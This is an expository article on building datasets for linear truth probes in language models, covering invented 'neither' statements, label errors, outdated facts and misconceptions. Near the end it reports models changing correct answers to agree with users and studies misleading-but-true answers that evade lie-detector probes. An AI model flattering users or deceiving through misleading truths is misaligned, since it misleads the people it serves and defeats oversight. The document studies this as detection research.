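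Researchers rarely know exactly what a model learned in training, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented the subjects of their "neither" statements. For example, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" names a city and a country that don't exist in the world or in fiction. The table gives the numbers of affirmative and negated statements in their three datasets, as listed in the version of the paper accepted for the EMNLP conference in 2026.

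| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 1,392 + 1,376 | 1,358 + 1,374 | 876 + 876 | 7,252 |
| Medical indications | 1,522 + 1,439 | 1,419 + 1,523 | 478 + 522 | 6,903 |
| Word definitions | 1,269 + 1,251 | 1,223 + 1,257 | 1,747 + 1,753 | 8,500 |

The real cities come from GeoNames, the drugs from the DrugBank database, and the words from a dictionary called WordsAPI. DrugBank describes in free text what each drug treats, so the researchers ran two programs that recognise disease names and kept a disease only if both found it. A false medical statement pairs a drug with a disease whose name shares no words with any disease on that drug's correct list. The word statements use three relations, including synonymy, as in "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay."

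To invent names, a program splits real ones into overlapping groups of letters and counts how often each group follows another. It then builds new names by choosing each next group with probability

p(next group j | current group i) = count(i → j) / count(i → any group).

The groups have three letters, or two for countries, so a new name usually looks like a real one without copying it. Of 500 invented cities, 310 did not appear in GeoNames. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then searched for these on Google and dropped any that differed from a real city by only one or two letters, which left 219. Similar checks reduced 500 invented drugs to 243 and 200 invented diseases to 131.

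### Two-way and three-way probes

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no third answer, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let such probes abstain. This procedure compares the probe's score for a new statement with its scores on a separate set of true and false statements. It rules out a label if the new statement fits that label worse than about 90 per cent of the statements in the set fit their own labels. The answer is the remaining label if exactly one is left, and "neither" if both or none are left.

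This works only if invented statements get unusual scores or fall between the two classes. But the difference-of-means probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B scored most statements about invented cities within the normal range for true or false ones, so it confidently classified statements about places that don't exist.

The two three-way probes were also trained on "neither" statements, and each combines separate linear classifiers for true, false and neither. One uses only the last token. The other, sAwMIL, uses every token, on the assumption that only a few carry the relevant information. It first fits a classifier to whole statements, then selects high-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second classifier to recognise them.

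The next table shows Matthews correlation coefficients for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones.

| Method | Cities | Medical | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means with abstention | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| sAwMIL | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The figures in the table cover every test statement. The paper's main figures for sAwMIL are slightly higher (1.00, 0.87 and 0.93 for this model) because they leave out statements on which the probe abstains. The two-way probes' abstentions count as answers, so those statements are not left out.

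The three-way probes kept their advantage in transfer tests across all 16 models, which have about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Each probe below was trained on one dataset and scored on the other two. All probes except sAwMIL used the last token of each statement.

| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medical | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means with abstention | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
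| Bürger and colleagues' probe with abstention | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Three-way, last token | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, without abstention | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The results in the last two rows are close, so most of the gain seems to come from the third label rather than the more elaborate method of choosing tokens. That method matters when nobody knows where the claim ends. When the simpler three-way probe had to score every token and keep the strongest answer, its results fell to between 0.24 and 0.40.

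The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the three-way probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of statements with invented names and the two-way probes on none. A large gap is therefore expected. A builder can fairly conclude that a probe trained only on true and false statements won't reliably abstain when the model knows nothing about the subject.

### Are true and false exact opposites?

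Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had separate classifiers for true and false, so they could compare the two directions. They argue that the cosine similarity would be −1 if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, but it was less negative for both three-way probes. They also computed the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 if both lie on a single line and 2 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 1.73 for the last-token probe and 1.93 for sAwMIL. Under the usual definition of effective rank, and assuming directions of equal length, these values correspond to cosines of about −0.8 and −0.5.

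They conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. But the third class could produce this result by itself, because each classifier separates one class from the other two combined. Suppose that true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and invented ones at (0, 1.73), so that truth lies on a single axis and invented names add a second feature. With classes of equal size, the differences of means are

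true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87)

false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 0.87) = (−1.5, −0.87).

The cosine between the two directions is (−2.25 + 0.75) / (2.25 + 0.75) = −0.5, although true and false are exact opposites in this example. It is above −1 because both directions also point away from the invented statements. The same thing can happen with the actual probes, but they are fitted differently, so their cosine need not match this one.

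The result is still good evidence that invented statements are not just halfway between true and false. To test whether true and false statements are symmetric, one could measure how far each class lies from neutral text without invented names.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what the models write. They shifted the activation along each direction just before the end of a claim, and compared the change in probability for the correct ending with the change for a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.16 for the difference of means, and 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' probe, which was trained without "neither" statements. The "neither" label therefore doesn't seem necessary for finding a direction that influences the output.

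### Unknown facts or strange words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. It is less certain that this signal means "unknown", because invented names appear in every "neither" statement and in no others. A probe could identify the "neither" statements by detecting names the model has never seen, even if the model did not represent whether it knows a fact.

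Because the invented names follow the letter patterns of real ones, unusual spelling should be a fairly weak clue that a name is invented. But the 219 invented cities appear in 876 affirmative statements, an average of four each. The researchers kept each pair of names within either the training or the test data, but did not do the same for individual names, so a probe could have memorised some of the invented cities. Transfer to another dataset rules out such memorisation, but a general signal for unfamiliar names would transfer just as well.

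A better test would vary the two properties separately, for example with statements like these:

| | The model can tell whether it is true | The model cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | "The city of Riga is in Latvia." | "Marie Curie's grandmother owned a grey cat." |
| Invented name | "If Staakess is in Latvia, Staakess is in Europe." | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |

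The three datasets mostly cover the top left and bottom right. If a probe trained on those two kinds of statement classified the cat statement as "neither" and the conditional statement as true, it would be responding to missing knowledge. The opposite result would mean that it was responding to strange names. A real experiment would need sentence forms that match more closely.

Real but obscure items cannot show which explanation is right. In the medical data, for example, "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labelled "true". A small model may contain no information about PR-104, and the name was probably also rare in its training data, so a probe would be expected to output "neither" under both explanations. Such items may be one reason sAwMIL did worst on the medical set, where it averaged 0.79, compared with 0.96 for cities and 0.87 for words.

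The models' own answers don't help much. When asked to choose among options that included "neither", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called 94 per cent of the statements about invented words false. About half of these statements were negated, so it must have called at least 88 per cent of the negated ones false. Rejecting both a claim and its negation is a plausible response to a meaningless word, but the model also called 46 per cent of the true statements about real words false, so part of the pattern is a general preference for answering "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge, and suggest using facts that postdate a model's training data.

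### Adding fictional statements

Fictional names don't refer to anything real, but a model may have encountered them often. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added 700 statements containing such names to the cities dataset, 804 to the medicine dataset and 2,448 to the words dataset. One example is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They also made a new group of invented names that follow the letter patterns of the fictional ones.

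They then trained a three-way probe, relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, and trained it again. The measure was the share of real true statements that the first probe had accepted and the second rejected:

retraction rate = statements accepted before and rejected after / statements accepted before.

In a parallel experiment without probes, the researchers put 100 statements from one group into the prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was true. Across 21 models, invented statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones, especially in the prompting experiment, where the rate often exceeded 50 per cent.

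Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters and that simple differences in wording cannot fully explain the results. The prompting experiment supports this better than the probe experiment does, because it used the same number of statements from each group. The probe experiment used 1,752 statements from the original group of invented cities and only 700 from the fictional group, and relabelling more statements can move a probe further.

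The results make it less likely that odd spelling is the whole explanation, since fictional names such as "Snozzberry" look odd too. But they do not distinguish familiarity with a name from knowledge of a fact, because a model trained on text about Bikini Bottom has been exposed to both the name and its location.

Dataset builders must also decide what "true" means for fictional statements. Dies and colleagues label them all "neither", even those that are correct within the story, because they want the probe to detect truth about the real world. This makes sense especially in medicine, where a fictional cure should not count as a real one. Casper and colleagues instead told their annotators that "Harry Potter is a wizard" is true. Ying and colleagues also label statements by what is true in the story, so "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in their data. Gemini 3 Pro wrote their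 set of about 1,200 fictional statements in true–false pairs.

Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between fictional and empirical statements, so labelling correct fictional statements "neither" may train the probe to separate statements that the model represents similarly. This labelling is reasonable if the probe must ignore fiction, but the resulting direction may be less useful for studying how the model represents truth in general.

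Some statements don't describe anything that could happen, even in a story. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) probes a model for information about whether language is coherent. This information was weak or absent in the model's input, grew stronger through the layers, and predicted the model's own judgement best at layers 17 and 18. It also carried over to kinds of sentence not in the training data.

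Classifiers that used only sentence length or vocabulary stayed near chance, so strange words are unlikely to explain the signal. The paper still does not claim that the model represents impossibility, because the signal might reflect only which combinations are compatible with patterns in language. The same caution applies to a dataset with invented names, where the names themselves also reveal the label.

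## Ambiguous statements, changing facts and label errors

A "neither" label lets dataset builders keep claims that nobody can judge without calling them true or false. Most truth datasets have only those two labels, so builders must either delete a doubtful statement or pick one. Quite a few doubtful statements have stayed in. Most of the examples below come from copies of Azaria and Mitchell's collection on Hugging Face, named *Companies true false*, *azaria mitchell filtered good* and *azaria mitchell*, the last of which also contains later additions. The example about tomatoes comes from CommonClaim.

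| Fault | Statement | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled truth value | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." | True | Botanists and cooks classify them differently |
| Unstated condition | "Oxygen is toxic for respiration." | False | Pure oxygen poisons divers at high pressure |
| Unstated boundary | "Pittsburgh has a population of approximately 1703266." | True | Fits the urban area; the city has about 300,000 people |
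| Unclear reference | "The Statue of Liberty is located in Tokyo." | False | Tokyo has a replica |
| Changed fact | "Brookfield Asset Management has headquarters in United States." | False | True since 2024 |
| Wrong label | "HDFC Bank operates in the industry of Banking." | False | It is a bank |

The disagreement over the tomato statement is about the meaning of a word, so more research would not settle it. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar case among the scientific facts, the statement that humans have five senses. Whether balance counts as a sixth depends on the definition of a sense.

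A few extra words can repair a statement with an unstated condition. The claim that Lima gets an hour of sunshine per day should specify the season, and the Pittsburgh claim should specify the boundary. "Brink is a river" should make clear what "brink" means. Sometimes the condition is hidden in the grammar. "Magnetism is a force that neither attracts nor repels certain materials" is labeled false, presumably because ChatGPT wrote it as the opposite of a true sentence. But magnets have no noticeable effect on wood, so the sentence is true if read literally.

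### Errors in the company statements

No full audit of the labels in Azaria and Mitchell's collection appears to have been published, but the first 100 rows of *Companies true false* give a rough idea of the error rate. At least three labels were wrong from the start. They imply that two banks, HDFC and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, are not in banking, and that British American Tobacco, which is based in London, has its headquarters in the United States. A fourth label is doubtful because it marks as false a description of Equinor as a holding company that produces and sells oil and gas, although Equinor does produce and sell both. Three or four errors in 100 rows are compatible with an error rate of anything from about 1 to 10 per cent in the whole set.

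Capital letters probably caused the two banking errors. Of the 32 statements about industries in these rows, all 18 labelled "true" have the industry in lower case ("banking"), and all 14 labelled "false" have it capitalised ("Banking"). If the program that checks for identical values compared "banking" with "Banking", it would have treated them as different and accepted a true statement as a false one.

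The capitals also reveal the label, so a probe trained on this set could classify about a third of the statements simply by detecting a capital letter near the end. Garg's wording-only classifier scored just 53 per cent on the company statements, perhaps because it converted the text to lower case first. Azaria and Mitchell's test on companies should be unaffected, because they trained those probes on the other topics, where the pattern does not seem to occur.

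The statements about inventors contain another kind of error that comes from a table. "Blaise Pascal lived in Poland/France" and the same claim about Leonardo da Vinci are both labeled "false", although Pascal was French and Leonardo spent his last years in France. The value "Poland/France" presumably belongs to an inventor who lived in both countries, and the program treated it as a single place.

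### Facts that changed after collection

Azaria and Mitchell took their companies from a 2022 list. Brookfield's label was correct then, but BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield Shifts Head Office to New York to Qualify for Indexes* (2024) reports that the company has since moved its head office from Toronto. The company on the list was also renamed Brookfield Corporation in December 2022, and a newly listed company took its old name. Most headquarters labels are more stable because they give only the country. For example, Caterpillar's move from Illinois to Texas in 2022 did not affect the dataset.

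Rankings change more often. One statement in the scientific facts set, labelled "true", is that Jupiter has the most moons in the solar system. Saturn took the record in 2019, but Jupiter regained it in February 2023 with 92 moons, according to Astronomy's *Jupiter now has 92 moons, surpassing Saturn for record* (2023). Azaria and Mitchell used the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the label was correct when ChatGPT wrote the sentence, though probably by luck. Later that year, astronomers raised Saturn's total to 145, as Gizmodo's *Put a Crown on It* reports. Saturn's total reached 274 in March 2025, according to UBC Science's *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons*.

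Some statements become dated only because a name changes. "Mbabane is a city in Swaziland" is labeled "true", and most readers would still accept it, but the country has called itself Eswatini since 2018.

### Why the model's training date matters

A language model learns only from text written before its training cutoff. If the cutoff is in 2023, its training text will place the headquarters of Brookfield Asset Management in Canada. A probe that classifies "Brookfield Asset Management has headquarters in United States" as false may then be reading the model correctly, even though the statement is now true. Researchers studying what the model represents should therefore label statements by the facts at the cutoff. Using the probe to catch false claims today requires current labels, and some errors will be unavoidable because the model never saw the newer facts.

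The same dataset can therefore need different labels for different models. LLaMA-2's cutoff is September 2022, when Saturn had the most known moons. The label on the Jupiter statement contradicts the most recent text LLaMA-2 could have learned from, but agrees with a lot of text from before 2019. It is hard to say which answer the model should represent as true.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied such facts directly. They collected 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, with the dates on which each position or company changed hands. They call a fact drifted for a given model if

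answer at the model's cutoff ≠ answer now.

They then asked six models 3,511 questions, such as who coaches a certain football club in 2026, and trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the fact had drifted. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.95 on facts not used in training, while Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe averaged only 0.53. Answers about drifted facts were generally wrong by 2026, so a probe that tracked current truth should have done better. Azaria and Mitchell's type probably scored outdated answers much like correct ones. On average, the models gave 31 per cent of outdated answers with more confidence than the median correct answer.

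It is less clear what the successful probe detects, since a model cannot contain news from after its training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects competition between possible holders of the post. It might also reflect how often such posts get a new holder.

The researchers' main evidence that the probe reads the model's own knowledge comes from giving identical prompts to two models, one with a training cutoff before a fact changed and one with a cutoff after. The earlier model's probe gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. The researchers compared one pair of models on 985 prompts, and the held-out fifth of the dataset contains only about 700. Unless they wrote extra prompts, the comparison must have included facts from the probes' training data,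 and probes that had memorised their labels would produce the same pattern.

### Dating the claim or choosing stable facts

Adding a date to a statement keeps its label correct when the facts change. "In 2022, Brookfield Asset Management had its headquarters in Canada" will stay true. This helps only if the model uses the date, and there is evidence that models do. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, identified attention heads that process time-specific knowledge. Disabling them made models worse at recalling facts for a given year but did not harm their recall of facts that don't change. The heads responded to phrases such as "In 2004" and to years described in words.

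A model may still know only one of the answers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) has a useful filter for this. It drops years with more than one correct answer and keeps a subject only if the model answers correctly for at least two years that have different answers, so a model that always repeats the most famous answer would fail.

Elbadry and colleagues found that drifted facts were concentrated in questions about years after the cutoff, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting the year in the prompt. Restricting the data to later years lowered AUROC by 0.07 on average. A truth dataset should therefore include each year equally often in true and false statements.

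It is simpler to leave out facts that change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) sorts 35 relations into three groups: 12 stable ones with a single answer, 10 stable ones with several answers, such as a country's neighbours, and 13 that change over time. LLaMA-2's answers had an average word-overlap score of 59 out of 100 on the single-answer relations, 51 on those with several answers and 27 on the changing ones. Leaving out the changing relations therefore also removes many facts that the model doesn't know.

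If a dataset mixes stable and changing relations, a truth probe could learn to detect changeable facts instead of false ones, for example if most of the true statements were about birthplaces and most of the false ones about football clubs. Linear probes could tell changing relations from stable single-answer ones with 85 to 89 per cent accuracy, even for relations not used in training. A classifier given only the words of the templates reached 64 per cent. Row swaps prevent this problem because the true and false statements use the same relations.

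### What annotators catch

Azaria and Mitchell had two people check the scientific facts ChatGPT generated, and removed 48 that at least one checker questioned. If each was a single statement, that is 7 per cent of the original 660. This is a lot for a small effort, but the statements about the five senses, magnetism and Jupiter's moons all passed the check.

For the sentences written by OPT-6.7B, they used the majority vote of three judges. If each judge independently made a mistake on a share r of the sentences, the majority would be wrong on

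3r²(1 − r) + r³

of them, which is 2.8 per cent when r is 10 per cent. But judges who search the same web pages don't make independent mistakes. Azaria and Mitchell report that pairs of judges agreed 97.82 per cent of the time. When three judges split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the judges must have split on about 3.3 per cent of the sentences, or 8 of the 245. The vote could change the outcome only for those eight. The judges were unanimous about Lima and "Brink is a river", so voting could not help there.

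Marks and Tegmark do not report how many ambiguous Spanish words they deleted by hand, so the yield of that method is unknown.

Language models can reduce the work of checking labels by picking out items for people to review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four models to flag suspicious labels in fact-verification benchmarks. Human annotators who reviewed the flagged items agreed on only 52.4 per cent of them, so the researchers added another round of annotation to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. They classed 159 items as ambiguous and attributed the error to the models in 68 cases. They corrected the wrong labels in one dataset and moved the ambiguous items to another, which seems better than forcing a label on them.

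*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) looked for label errors in four datasets that test whether a text agrees with its source. The more confident a language model was in disagreeing with a label, the more likely the label was to be wrong. A dataset builder with little time could start by rechecking the labels with the most confident disagreements. This won't find errors caused by misconceptions that the models share with the annotators.

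### Random errors lower every score

Label errors that are independent of the probe's own pull its measured accuracy towards one half, as with GPT-4's labels for the OPT sentences. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a probe that is really 95 per cent accurate scores

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

If the share e of wrong labels is known, one can work backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

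Random errors also do not change the ranking of probes on average. Probes with true accuracies of 95 and 90 per cent would score 90.5 and 86 per cent, so a researcher would still choose the better one.

In training, random errors do little harm to the difference of means. If the classes are equal in size and a share e of the labels in each is wrong, the expected difference becomes

(1 − 2e)(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

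The direction is the same, only shorter. Logistic regression is more vulnerable because it can bend its direction to fit the wrong labels.

### Errors that follow popular belief

When labels are wrong, a probe can score higher by tracking common belief instead of truth. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements concern popular misconceptions, and that the labels repeat the popular mistake in all 50 cases. One probe tracks truth correctly 98 per cent of the time, and another tracks common belief equally well.

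| Statements | Agreement with labels, truth probe | Agreement with labels, belief probe |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary statements | 931 | 931 |
| 50 misconceptions | 1 | 49 |
| All 1,000 | 93.2% | 98.0% |

With correct labels, the two totals would be reversed. Random errors at the same 5 per cent rate only lowered both scores, but these errors make the worse truth probe look better. Collecting more data labelled in the same way would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

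Training on such labels can also produce a probe for belief instead of truth. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for truth and one for common belief, each +1 or −1. Ordinary true statements are at (1, 1) and ordinary false ones at (−1, −1). Half of the misconceptions are false but believed, at (−1, 1), and half are true but disbelieved, at (1, −1). If misconceptions make up 5 per cent of each class and the labels follow belief, the difference of means is (1.8, 2), which leans slightly towards belief. With correct labels it would be (2, 1.8). Logistic regression leans much further towards belief, because only the belief coordinate separates the mislabelled data perfectly. With enough training, its direction approaches (0, 1), which gives truth no weight.

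A small set of misconceptions with carefully checked labels would distinguish a belief probe from a truth probe more reliably than another thousand ordinary statements. In the example above, the truth probe would score 98 per cent on such a set and the belief probe 2 per cent.

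## Keeping only simple, uncontroversial facts

Most builders of truth datasets leave out misconceptions and other disputed claims. Marks and Tegmark justify this most fully. They wanted to know whether a model represents truth in the same way across subjects and sentence forms. If a probe fails on a difficult claim, the model may lack a common representation of truth, or it may not have learned the fact. The second explanation is unlikely for a simple statement such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'."

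Their curated datasets follow three criteria:

1. The scope is clear. "Truth" means factual correctness, and only declarative statements of fact have it.
2. The statements are simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous, so the models very likely understand them.
3. The builder controls the variety. Each dataset has one topic and one template, and the variety comes from combining datasets that differ in topic or structure.

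The scope excludes deception and compliance as well as question answering. Someone who says "I like that plan" about a plan they dislike is being dishonest, but has not misstated a fact about the world. A model that says Paris is in Egypt when instructed to answer incorrectly is following its instructions by writing a false statement.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad defend a similar restriction by appeal to construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They argue that a test for truth needs statements with a clear, verifiable truth value that does not depend on context or on how the statement is put together. Each of their statements therefore relates only two things, such as a drug and a disease. They acknowledge that they don't know how their probe would handle statements with several facts.

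### The argument from labels

Levinstein and Herrmann think that this restriction creates a problem of its own. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A probe learns to predict labels, which match the truth only if they are correct.
2. The builder must therefore choose claims that people can label with confidence. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment.
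3. Among the remaining claims, the true ones tend to share other properties. They are commonly believed, easy to verify and stated in textbooks.
4. A probe that detects one of these properties will score as well as a truth probe, even on held-out data of the same kind.
5. Researchers want to use the probe on claims whose truth they don't know, where these properties and truth may no longer coincide.

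Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven such properties. They accept that better data can rule out some of them, but not all, because the dataset builder would eventually need claims that nobody can label reliably. The table pairs each property with statements that would distinguish it from truth.

| What the probe might detect | Statements that separate it from truth | Can people label them reliably? |
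|---|---|---|
| True and not negated | True negations | Yes |
| True and in the style of Wikipedia | Truths in casual language | Yes |
| True and socially acceptable to say | Accurate but tactless remarks | Yes |
| True and commonly believed | Obscure truths | Yes |
| True and easily verified online | Long sums with random numbers | Yes |
| True or believed by most Westerners | Popular misconceptions | Yes, with care |
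| Believed by person X | X's known mistakes | Yes, unless X wrote the labels |
| True or asserted in textbooks | Textbook errors | Only errors that experts have found |
| Accepted by the scientific community | Errors in current science | No, only past errors |
| True or ambiguous | Ambiguous statements | Only with a third label |
| True and verifiable | Truths that nobody can verify | No |

The argument is therefore right about verifiability, because labeling an unverifiable truth would require verifying it. The closest substitutes are claims that experts settled after a model's training cutoff, which were true but unverified when the model was trained. But the training data may not have been enough to determine that these claims were true, so a probe's failure on them would be weak evidence against the probe.

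Most of the other properties are easier to separate from truth than the argument suggests.

### Obscure truths and sums

Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". This seems too strong, because most people have no opinion about whether Bokaro is in India, and most people who don't speak Spanish have none about what "silla" means. A probe that detected only statements that are both true and commonly believed would reject many of the true statements in these sets. The more serious alternative is that a probe detects agreement with reference works, because the labels come from them.

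Arithmetic can test that alternative. "58,213 × 7 = 407,491" is true, but it is probably not in any reference work, and hardly anyone has considered it. A program can label any number of such statements. The number comparisons that Marks and Tegmark built are similar, since reference works are unlikely to state that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. Training on these comparisons would be unlikely to produce a probe for "stated in reference works", yet in the larger models the resulting probes also classified Spanish-English translation statements accurately. Arithmetic is a fair test only if the model can do it.

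### Misconceptions

Misconceptions separate truth from belief more directly, because the two point in opposite directions. Suppose again that an activation has one coordinate for truth and one for common belief, each +1 or −1. If a share m of the statements in each class concerns misconceptions, and all the labels are correct, the difference of means is

(2, 2(1 − 2m)).

When 10 per cent of the training data are misconceptions, the belief coordinate in a difference-of-means probe still has 80 per cent of the weight of the truth coordinate. Its weight falls to zero only when misconceptions make up half of the data. Adding a few misconceptions to the training data therefore does little to correct the probe, though they are useful for testing it.

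TruthfulQA is an obvious source, but some of its reference answers are wrong or outdated, according to *HalluLens* (2025). *DISCO* (2025) uses a newer version, from which TruthfulQA's creators removed outdated questions, leaving 791 of the original 817.

The wording of misconceptions can also reveal the label. A myth is usually affirmative ("Ostriches bury their heads in sand") and its correction usually contains "not", so a probe could learn to classify negated statements as true. Balancing the dataset requires false statements that contain a negation, which are easy to get wrong. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which aims to remove surface cues from truthfulness benchmarks, includes instructions for writing them, with examples of failed attempts. One is "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", which was meant to be false but is true. "The Great Wall is not too small to see from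 the Moon" would work, because it denies something true.

Sturgeon and colleagues come closest to testing belief directly, although they use beliefs from the past. For each of 15 historical characters, Claude wrote 120 falsehoods that people of the time believed and 120 on similar topics that they would have rejected. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's data gave the believed falsehoods an average score of −1.10 and the rejected ones −0.97, while truths accepted at the time scored +0.41. Past belief therefore did not raise a falsehood's score.

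The model did represent the difference between the two kinds of falsehood, since a separate probe told them apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But that probe's direction was unrelated to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). This makes it less likely that past belief explains why outdated claims scored well above ordinary false statements in the same study. Claude's sentences are more varied than the templates in the training data, which may have raised the scores of both kinds.

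Modern texts, however, describe the luminiferous aether as a discarded idea, so a model has plenty of evidence against it. The test doesn't cover myths that many people still repeat, which might score differently.

### Training without labels

Builders could try to avoid labels by using contrast-consistent search, which needs only pairs of statements with opposite truth values, so in principle its training data could include claims that nobody has settled. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA-30B, pairing statements about scientific facts and companies with their negations. Accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, and 50 is the minimum for this method. Most of the probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, affirmative statements scored 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true.

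They also argue that logical consistency cannot single out truth, because the probabilities that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1, just as the probabilities of "true" and "false" do.

This is correct, but the method imposes a different condition by comparing a claim with its negation. If the claim is an obscure truth, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would give both a score of 0. The two scores should add up to 1, so the consistency penalty is (1 − 0 − 0)² = 1, the largest possible. Obscure truths can therefore penalize a probe for this property even without labels.

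Without labels, misconceptions cannot rule out a probe that tracks popular belief instead of truth. If most people believe a myth, they reject its negation, so the probe scores the myth 1 and its negation 0 and incurs no penalty, even though the correct scores are the reverse.

### Truth and probable text

Marks and Tegmark do answer one objection well by using negated sets, in which true statements tend to be the less probable ones, to separate truth from how likely text is to appear in training data. Their control set of likely and unlikely text also helps distinguish the two.

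But adding negations cannot separate truth from general acceptance, because negating a statement reverses both. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is an improbable sentence, but anyone who knows where Paris is will accept it.

### Five kinds of truth

If simple facts taught a probe something narrow, it should fail on other kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues tested this with five kinds.

| Kind | True example | False example |
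|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong. |

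The ethical examples come from an existing dataset of everyday actions, with the verdict on each action as the model's reply. For the other four kinds, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true statements and made each one false by adding "not", using an opposite, changing a number or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed poor and ambiguous statements by hand.

On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind of statement transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This is good evidence against the narrower alternatives, because a probe for textbook facts would be unlikely to work on statements about Peter Pan or conduct in court.

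It is weaker evidence that the probes detect truth instead of general acceptance. The empirical statements came from a prompt for widely known, uncontroversial and easily verifiable facts, so they have the properties that Levinstein and Herrmann worry about. "Peter Pan can fly" is not a fact about the world, so if a probe scores it as true, that fits detecting general acceptance at least as well as detecting truth. The ethical labels also record what people generally accept.

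Gemini made the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so the word appears mostly in false statements and gives probes another cue. If a quarter of the false statements contained "not" and none of the true ones did, a classifier using only that word would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. That is far below the probes' performance, but all four sets share the cue, so it could help a probe transfer between them. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and type of probe by how well they transferred among the five kinds, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

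A model can have more than one truth direction even when probes transfer well. Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked across many kinds of data and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still did well on the kind of truth they were trained on but were close to chance on the others. A probe trained on one kind of simple fact can therefore mix a general direction with one specific to that kind.

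The general direction may also have less effect on what the model writes. When the researchers shifted activations in Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specific directions made correct answers to factual questions slightly more probable relative to wrong ones, while the general direction made them slightly less probable.

The same probes had failed on answers that the model changed to agree with the user. They still failed when Ying and colleagues limited the test to questions the model had originally answered correctly, where the answers that agreed with the user were factually wrong. This makes it harder to set the failure aside as compliance, which Marks and Tegmark exclude. The model may have been persuaded, since the prompts presented the user as an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford. The extra training that turns a model into an assistant also explains part of the failure. Before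 that training, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the 70B model, compared with 0.62 afterwards.

### True statements that mislead

A statement can deceive without being false. In an American court case, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it hid that he had also had personal accounts. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses the case to argue that a truth probe would miss this kind of deception.

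To test this, Berger trained probes on a version of Azaria and Mitchell's collection and wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that is not false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger trained and tested one set of probes on bare statements and the other on statements that followed a question in a short dialogue. The table shows how often each probe classified the answers as false.

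| Model | Format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bare statement | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bare statement | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Bare statement | 79% | 57% | 28% |
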